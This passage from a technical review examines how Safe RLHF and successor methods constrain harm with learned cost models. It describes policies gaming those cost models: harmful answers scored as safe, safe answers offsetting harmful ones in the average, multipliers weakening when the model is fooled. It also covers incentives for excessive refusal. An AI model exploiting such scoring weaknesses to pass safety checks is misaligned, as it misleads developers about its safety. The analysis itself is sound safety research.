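A second example in the paper has a similar problem. It reports a Safe RLHF loss of 12.2 for a safe answer with a cost of −0.92 and an unsafe one with a cost of 2.61, and treats this as evidence that training punishes correctly ordered scores. But the calculation enters the safe answer as the "winner," which in Dai and colleagues' data means the more harmful answer. Swapping the two gives a loss of about 0.44.

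The measurements are more convincing than the derivation. Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on safe/unsafe labels from the Safe RLHF training data and compared it with Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 test answers, 466 safe and 534 unsafe. The cost model correctly labeled all the unsafe answers but only 44 of the safe ones. The classifier correctly labeled 526 unsafe answers and 444 safe ones.

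These figures give the cost model an overall accuracy of 57.8%, far below the roughly 85% that Dai and colleagues report. The model catches every unsafe answer but also rejects nearly every safe one, so it may be scoring everything too high, perhaps because the input format or test set differs from the original. Moving the cutoff would show whether it can still separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Beaver-v3's scores are also evidence against a basic flaw in the loss. The unified cost model scored most of Beaver-v3's answers below zero, which would be unlikely if the same training recipe always produced models that reject safe answers.

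Still, the classifier's 97% accuracy shows that labels alone can be enough to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. That accuracy doesn't make the classifier better at keeping harmful answers out of the accepted set. In the 1,000-prompt test mentioned earlier, human experts checked every answer that either model accepted, for both teams' policies.

| Answers from | Scored by | Accepted | Harmful among accepted | Harmful share |
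|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF policy | Safe RLHF cost model | 94 | 8 | 8.5% |
| Safe RLHF policy | Classifier | 786 | 72 | 9.2% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF policy | Safe RLHF cost model | 230 | 13 | 5.7% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF policy | Classifier | 898 | 56 | 6.2% |

The paper describes its classifier as agreeing with human safety judgments about 92% of the time, which matches the share of accepted answers that experts confirmed as safe. The older cost model did slightly better on that measure. The classifier accepted four to eight times as many answers as the older model, which makes it much more useful as a training signal, but each accepted answer was about as likely to be harmful, meaning that κ, in Wachi and colleagues' terms, barely changed.

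The classifier is a Llama 2 chat model with its last six layers retrained. Its training data deliberately includes harmless answers that contain alarming words, and the annotators marked an answer unsafe if it contained information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's apparent intent. Meta had already trained the base model for safety, which may explain part of the improvement.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* changed the cost model and the penalty together in its human preference tests, but changed them one at a time in a smaller ablation. Human evaluators judged 64.0% of answers safe when the policy trained with Safe RLHF's cost model and multiplier. Replacing only the cost model with the paper's classifier raised this to 75.3%, and replacing only the multiplier with a fixed penalty raised it to 70.3%. Changing both raised it to 93.6%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined.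 The evaluation prompts and the classifier's training data both came from the team's own dataset, which gave the classifier an advantage.

Supporters of comparison-based cost models can reasonably reply that rankings give the policy information about which of two unsafe answers is worse, while a classifier may not. The classifier runs from 2023 support this reply. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their binary labels leave out degrees of harm and dependence on context.

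Their classifier does limit one kind of exploitation. Its output always lies between 0 and 1, so a harmful answer wrongly scored as perfectly safe can't gain much from its cost score. Safe RLHF's cost has no lower bound, so a mistaken score of −10 counts for ten times as much as a mistaken −1. A developer could also get this protection by setting a minimum on an ordinary cost model's scores.

### Refusals with a low cost

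A refusal is usually harmless, so its low cost is often accurate, and a policy that refuses too often may only be weighting cost too heavily against reward. The policy is exploiting the cost model when a refusal gets a much lower cost than an equally harmless useful answer.

Harmlessness comparisons can produce this gap. Annotators rank both answers in a pair even if both are safe, and a refusal often looks more cautious, so the cost model learns to give it a lower cost. Suppose a useful, safe answer has a reward three points higher than a refusal's and a cost five points higher. Under R − λC, the refusal scores higher once λ passes 0.6, even though both answers are harmless. The preference models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained only on harmlessness comparisons showed this bias strongly, and Anthropic's early policies learned a stock reply to sensitive questions.

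Safe RLHF's cost model gives some refusals high costs. Pandit and colleagues report that it gave a positive cost, 0.70, to the reply "No—social engineering is dangerous and unethical; do not attempt it," and 0.80 to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith. If the model reacts to words such as "dangerous," training would favor vague answers that never name the danger over refusals that explain it. This is a guess about what a policy would learn, because the examples only show how the model scored finished answers.

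An answer can also combine the wording of a refusal with harmful content, as Beaver-v1's reply about murder weapons did. When asked how to launder money through a business, the Safe RLHF policy called it highly illegal, advised against it, and then described moving the money through a series of accounts. Pandit and colleagues don't report the answer's learned cost, so it is unclear whether this was a false acceptance.

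XSTest measures excessive refusal more directly. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as questions about "killing" a computer process, and 200 similar prompts that are actually harmful. Human judges approved 221 of the Safe RLHF policy's answers to the harmless prompts and 225 of the Certifiable Safe RLHF policy's. The policies therefore mishandled about 12% and 10% of these prompts, which suggests that neither refuses indiscriminately. On the harmful prompts, the judges counted 179 and 191 correct refusals.

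Safe RLHF's cost model disagreed with these judges almost completely. It rated as acceptable only 18 of its own policy's answers to the harmless prompts and, based on how the scoring method appears to work, only 14 of the refusals. A policy trained for long against scores like these should have learned to avoid most of the answers the judges approved. It didn't, so the cost model probably behaved differently during training than in this test.

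In the ablation, evaluators found 4.8% of all answers safe but unhelpful with Safe RLHF's cost model and multiplier, 9.7% with the classifier and the same multiplier, and 3.3% with the classifier and the fixed penalty. Replacing the cost model with the classifier while keeping the multiplier raised the share of safe answers by 11 points, but almost half of that gain came from unhelpful answers. When Pandit and colleagues raised the fixed penalty weight to 30 in another run, their own classifier scored every answer as safe, including the answers to jailbreak prompts, but many had very low helpfulness scores.

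One way to remove the incentive to refuse is to ignore differences in cost between answers that are already safe. Pandit and colleagues do this when they choose among sampled answers. They score each answer as

R − λ · max(C − d, 0),

where d is the cost limit. A refusal gains nothing from a cost below the limit, so a useful safe answer with a higher reward always beats it. The same rule leaves the reward model to choose among all the answers that the cost model accepts. When λ is large, this is almost exactly the constrained best-of-N that Wachi and colleagues analyzed, and a false acceptance with a high reward wins here too.

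Pandit and colleagues prove that the chosen answer's cost stays close to the limit if λ is large enough and at least one sampled answer is within the limit. This guarantee applies to the cost their model assigns, not to the true harm, and they show that the possible effect of scoring errors grows with the number of sampled answers, N. They tested the method by sampling ten answers to each of 80 prompts and having an expert judge the selected answers. With their own policy, the expert judged 76 of the 80 selected answers safe and 73 both safe and helpful, compared with 49 and 44 for the Safe RLHF policy. Repeating the test with 100 or 1,000 samples per prompt would show whether harmful selections become more common.

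## Exploitation of the averaged constraint and the multiplier

Safe RLHF would have a weakness even with a perfectly accurate cost model, because its limit applies only to the average cost. Suppose a policy answers 90 prompts with a cost of −3 and 10 prompts with a cost of +20. The average is −0.7, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though 10% of its answers are harmful.

The multiplier adds a different weakness because it responds to the cost model's scores. A cost model that misses some harm also weakens the penalty on the harm it detects.

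### Compensation across prompts

A policy can give more harmful answers without exceeding the limit on average cost by making its safe answers safer. If safe answers have a cost of −3 and harmful ones +20, the average stays within the limit until 13% of the answers are harmful. That share rises to 17% if safe answers are at −4, and to 33% if they are at −10. Users gain very little from the extra safety, since annotators would rarely object to an answer with a cost of −3.

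A stricter limit makes it harder for safe answers to offset harmful ones, but doesn't prevent it. Under the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds, about 12% of answers could still be harmful if the safe ones scored −6.

Compensation also depends on the mix of prompts. If the share of prompts that draw harmful answers rises from 10% to 20%, the average cost goes from −0.7 to +1.6 and the same behavior breaks the limit. Adding harmless prompts to the training set makes the limit easier to meet without changing any answer to a dangerous prompt.

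Counting every negative cost as zero before averaging can expose compensation. In the example, the resulting mean is 2.0, and making the safe answers safer doesn't lower it.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem "safety compensation" and show it in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although the cost model scored nearly half of its answers as unsafe. Further training under the averaged limit did not make it safer. Training that penalized only positive costs reduced the number of unsafe answers.

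### Penalizing only the positive costs

Their method, RePO, maximizes

E[R − λ · max(C, 0)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and updates the weight by

λ(k+1) = min{λ(k) + α · (average of max(C, 0)), λ_max}.

When an answer's cost is below zero, only its helpfulness affects training, so the policy gains nothing by lowering the cost further, for example by refusing. The weight λ never falls, because the average of the positive parts of the costs can't be negative.

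RePO tries to enforce the cost limit on every answer that Dai and colleagues originally wanted. Du and colleagues explain that this limit is hard for a neural network to meet because it covers every possible response. A language model normally gives every answer at least a tiny probability, so some violation always remains, and λ would keep rising without the cap λ_max. With the cap, a harmful answer can still outscore a safe one if its reward advantage exceeds λ_max times its cost.

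In the earlier example with four answers, when M's cost was scored correctly, the averaged limit led to a policy that gave the harmful answer H a third of the time and the useful safe answer A otherwise. Under RePO without a KL penalty, the policy always gives A once λ passes 0.75. But if the cost model scores M as safe, the RePO policy always gives M, because M gets no penalty and is more helpful than A. RePO therefore stops safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, but it relies even more on the cost model's cutoff between safe and unsafe.

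Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two small models, using the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The table shows the average cost and the share of answers scored as safe, first by that cost model and then by GPT-4.

| Starting model | Policy | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
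| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF policy built on Llama had an average cost almost seven points below zero, but the cost model scored nearly a quarter of its answers as harmful. The two policies trained from Alpaca had similar average costs, but the one trained with Safe RLHF gave more than twice as many harmful answers as the other.

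GPT-4's ratings are useful because RePO was trained against the cost model used in the other column. However, GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure false acceptances. Peng and colleagues describe the comparison as an ablation of the rectified penalty, but RePO also changes the update to λ so that it never falls, which could explain part of the improvement. In addition, the Alpaca version of Safe RLHF was a released model that another team had trained.

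### A high-confidence limit on the average

Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished policy meets its limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside, train a candidate policy on the rest, then measure its costs on the reserved prompts. The policy passes if

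average cost + t · s/√m ≤ τ,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m the number of test prompts, τ the limit, and t a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that depends on the chosen confidence level. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can fall back on the original model.

The algorithm is guaranteed to have at most a probability δ, for example 10%, of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This guarantee assumes that the average of the test costs is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test.

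A policy that offsets harmful answers with safe ones can pass this test. In the example with 90 answers at −3 and 10 at +20, the standard deviation is 6.9. With 100 test prompts and δ at 10%, the upper bound is +0.19 and the policy fails. With 4,000 prompts and the same proportions, the bound is −0.56 and the policy passes, although 10% of its answers are still harmful. More data makes the certificate more reliable, but it still doesn't cover individual answers.

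The training stage requires the average plus K times the standard deviation to stay within the limit, with K deliberately larger than the test needs. With batches of 64 answers and 4,000 reserved prompts, the formula gives a K of about 0.69, and the example policy scores +4.0. Training would then discourage the policy's few very harmful answers, because they contribute most of the spread.

The certificate is also only as reliable as the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on harmlessness rankings alone, without the safe/unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so an average cost below zero doesn't reliably mean that most of the policy's answers are safe.

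The tests of the guarantee were small. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the algorithm never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 9% would do the same about 6% of the time, so the trials barely support the 10% guarantee. In another test, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, HC-RLHF met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run.

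GPT-4 also compared the two methods on 100 test prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF's answer on harmlessness for 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's for 29. On helpfulness, the counts were 55 and 30. Both methods used the same reward and cost models, so the stricter limit probably helped, but a comparison of one pair of policies is weak evidence.

### Limits on the distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, a later paper from the same group (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), replaces the limit on the average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Its method, RAD, sorts the trained policy's costs from lowest to highest, does the same for the reference policy, and compares the two lists rank by rank. If the trained policy's cost is no higher at any rank, its cost distribution is safer in a strong sense called first-order stochastic dominance.

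RAD requires

average over ranks of max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the cost at rank q and κ is the required improvement. A developer can also weight the ranks. Equal weights correspond to the average cost, and putting all the weight on the worst 10% gives a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

The guarantee is that the policy's weighted cost is lower than the reference policy's by at least κ minus a correction for any ranks where the policy is worse. The full improvement of κ is guaranteed only if that correction is zero. Chittepu and colleagues expect the correction to shrink toward zero near convergence, but the constraint doesn't require it to.

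RAD's constraint counts improvements and ignores deterioration, so lower costs on safe answers can still compensate for higher costs on harmful ones. Suppose the reference policy has the costs in the example, and training lowers the safe answers from −3 to −15 while raising the harmful ones from +20 to +30. The average counted improvement is 10.8, which satisfies the κ of 10 used in the experiments. With equal weights, the constraint is looser than a limit on the average, because any policy that lowers the average cost by κ satisfies it. Weighting only the worst 10% blocks this example, since the costs there have risen.

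The experiments fit this analysis. Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model three times for each choice of weights, using the same reward and cost models as their Safe RLHF baseline. The cost model scored 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, 92% of those from RAD with equal weights, and 97% of those from the CVaR version. The CVaR version gave fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF but had a higher average cost, which is the quantity Safe RLHF limits.

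GPT-4o-mini then compared the policies' harmlessness on HarmBench, whose prompts were not used to train any of the models. RAD with equal weights won 38% of its comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 40%. A version that weighted high costs exponentially more won 28% and lost 20%, with ties in the rest. The CVaR version won 29% and lost 25%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Using the whole distribution does not help by itself, but emphasizing the worst costs seems to help modestly, though the CVaR version was somewhat less helpful.

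The table applies the different limits to the example. RAD is missing because its result depends on the reference policy.

| Method | Quantity it checks | Value in the example | Result with a limit of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | −0.7 | Within the limit |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Positive part of the average | 0 | No penalty |
| HC-RLHF, 4,000 test prompts | Upper bound on the average | −0.56 | Passes |
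| RePO | Average of the positive parts | 2.0 | Penalty |

### When the measured cost is too low

HC-RLHF and RAD keep an adjustable multiplier, so they share another problem with Safe RLHF. Suppose the policy learns to give harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe. The measured average cost drops and the multiplier λ falls, which gives the reward model more influence and weakens the penalty on harmful answers that the cost model scores correctly. In the example with four answers and a KL penalty, scoring M as safe lowered λ from about 0.67 to 0.26, which let the policy keep giving H as well as M.

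*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that the best λ is zero if the policy trained only on reward already meets the limit according to the cost model. If the cost model wrongly scores that policy as within the limit, Safe RLHF therefore becomes ordinary RLHF on the reward model.

How quickly this can happen depends on the update rule, which changes ln λ by α · λ · J_C at each step. The table uses a step size α of 0.04 and no cap on λ.

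| Starting λ | Measured excess cost J_C | λ after 1 step | λ after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.887 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | +3 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| 1 | +3 | 1.13 | Above 100 |

Because λ appears on both sides of the update, a small multiplier changes slowly. Each step changes 1/λ by roughly α · J_C, so λ takes about 75 steps to fall from 1 to 0.1 when J_C is −3, and another 75 to return to 1 when J_C is +3. If the cost model detects only part of the harm and measures an excess of +0.5, the recovery takes about 450 steps. With λ at 0.1, the reward gets 91% of the weight in Dai and colleagues' normalized objective. An additive update, which adds α · J_C to λ, would raise λ from 0.1 to 0.22 in one step at J_C = +3.

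A large multiplier has the opposite problem. After ten steps at +3, nearly all the weight is on harm, so the policy has a strong incentive to refuse. This may be why *Safe RLHF-V* needed a cap to stop its model from collapsing.

The update rule implies that λ should fall when the cost model is fooled. Testing this prediction would require recording λ throughout training, along with harm ratings from an independent judge. The prediction would be right if λ fell while judged harm stayed level or rose, and harm that the cost model could detect became more common afterwards.

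### Delay and oscillation

The multiplier λ also responds late, because J_C in Safe RLHF is a moving average of recent costs. If the average covers 20 batches and the policy's cost jumps from −3 to +3, the average stays negative for nine more batches, and λ keeps falling even though the policy is over the limit. λ takes about 19 batches to return to its pre-jump value. HC-RLHF uses running estimates of both the mean and the variance, so it has the same kind of delay. A shorter average would react faster but would pass more random variation on to λ.

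Even without a delay, λ and the policy can oscillate indefinitely, as in the four-answer example. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a simple problem in which one variable is updated to raise x · y and the other to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates spiral slowly outward, and after 100 steps they are 64% further from the solution than at the start.

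In a tiny version of the RLHF problem with one prompt and two answers, one answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the constraint allows the first answer at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives that answer exactly 30% of the time, so it is the best policy. Standard updates still oscillated and never settled.

The correct multiplier λ in this problem is exactly 1, where the two answers tie. With the KL weight of 0.05 that Li and colleagues used, the optimal policy at λ = 0.9 would use the first answer 76% of the time. Small errors in λ can therefore cause large violations, and each violation pushes λ back the other way.

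Li and colleagues' remedy is an "optimistic" update, which extrapolates from the last two measurements. If the measured excess cost falls from +2 to +1, the update uses 0, so the multiplier λ stops rising before the policy reaches the limit. They prove that the final policy converges to the best one in an idealized setting, and to somewhere near it when the policy is a neural network.

They tested the method on Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models. The optimistic version met the constraint, while standard updates ended with worse safety scores. However, they deliberately chose large step sizes to make standard training unstable, including 0.5 for λ, compared with 0.01 in the first round of Safe RLHF. The experiment therefore shows that instability is possible with a real model, but not how common it is at ordinary settings. It also can't show whether a steadier λ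 reduces exploitation, because the same reward and cost models supplied the evaluation scores.

### Fixing the penalty

Certifiable Safe RLHF avoids a drifting multiplier by applying a fixed weight λ to any excess of the average cost over its limit. Pandit and colleagues prove that if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the constraint. With λ this large, the penalty for any bigger violation outweighs the most reward it could gain. If rewards can also be negative, the possible gain is 2 · R_max and λ needs to be twice as large. In practice, the team chose a moderate λ by experiment without estimating R_max.

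The penalty acts like a multiplier that equals λ when the measured average cost is over the limit and zero when it isn't, whereas training on R − νC always gives harm the same weight. It returns at full strength as soon as the measured cost crosses the limit, so there is no delay while a small λ grows back.

But the weaknesses of using the measured average remain. In the example with 90 safe answers and 10 harmful ones, the average is below zero, so the penalty disappears. If the policy exploits errors in the cost model to bring the average under the limit, the penalty also disappears at once rather than over many steps, and the policy then trains on the reward model alone. In the four-answer example without a KL penalty, any λ above 1/6 gives the same policy as the constraint, a mixture of H and M in which every answer is harmful.

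Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety on average. They argue that enforcing it for each answer would mean optimizing against the single worst violation, which would be brittle. RePO offers a middle course by penalizing the average of all the violations instead of the worst one.

Their classifier's scores, which run from 0 to 1, also reduce compensation, because a safe answer can't have a negative cost that offsets the cost of a harmful one. If the classifier were perfectly accurate and certain, the average cost would equal the share of harmful answers, and a limit of 0.05 would allow at most 5% of answers to be harmful. A developer could also use such scores with an adjustable multiplier, so this benefit comes from the cost model rather than the fixed penalty.

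### What an adjustable weight still offers

The case for the multiplier is that it responds to any harm the cost model does detect, whereas with reward shaping someone has to notice the problem and change the weight by hand.

The multiplier λ responds quickly when it starts at a reasonable value. If new attack prompts raise the measured excess cost to +3, a λ of 1 more than doubles within five steps. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 in the HC-RLHF experiment, which suggests that the multiplier can usually bring the measured average to moderate targets, though each target had only one run.

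A developer could keep much of this benefit by giving λ a minimum as well as a maximum. With a minimum of 0.5, harm would have at least a third of the weight in the normalized objective, however low the measured cost, and λ would recover much sooner when the cost model detected new harm. But harm would keep that weight even when the policy really was safe, which could make the policy refuse more than it should.
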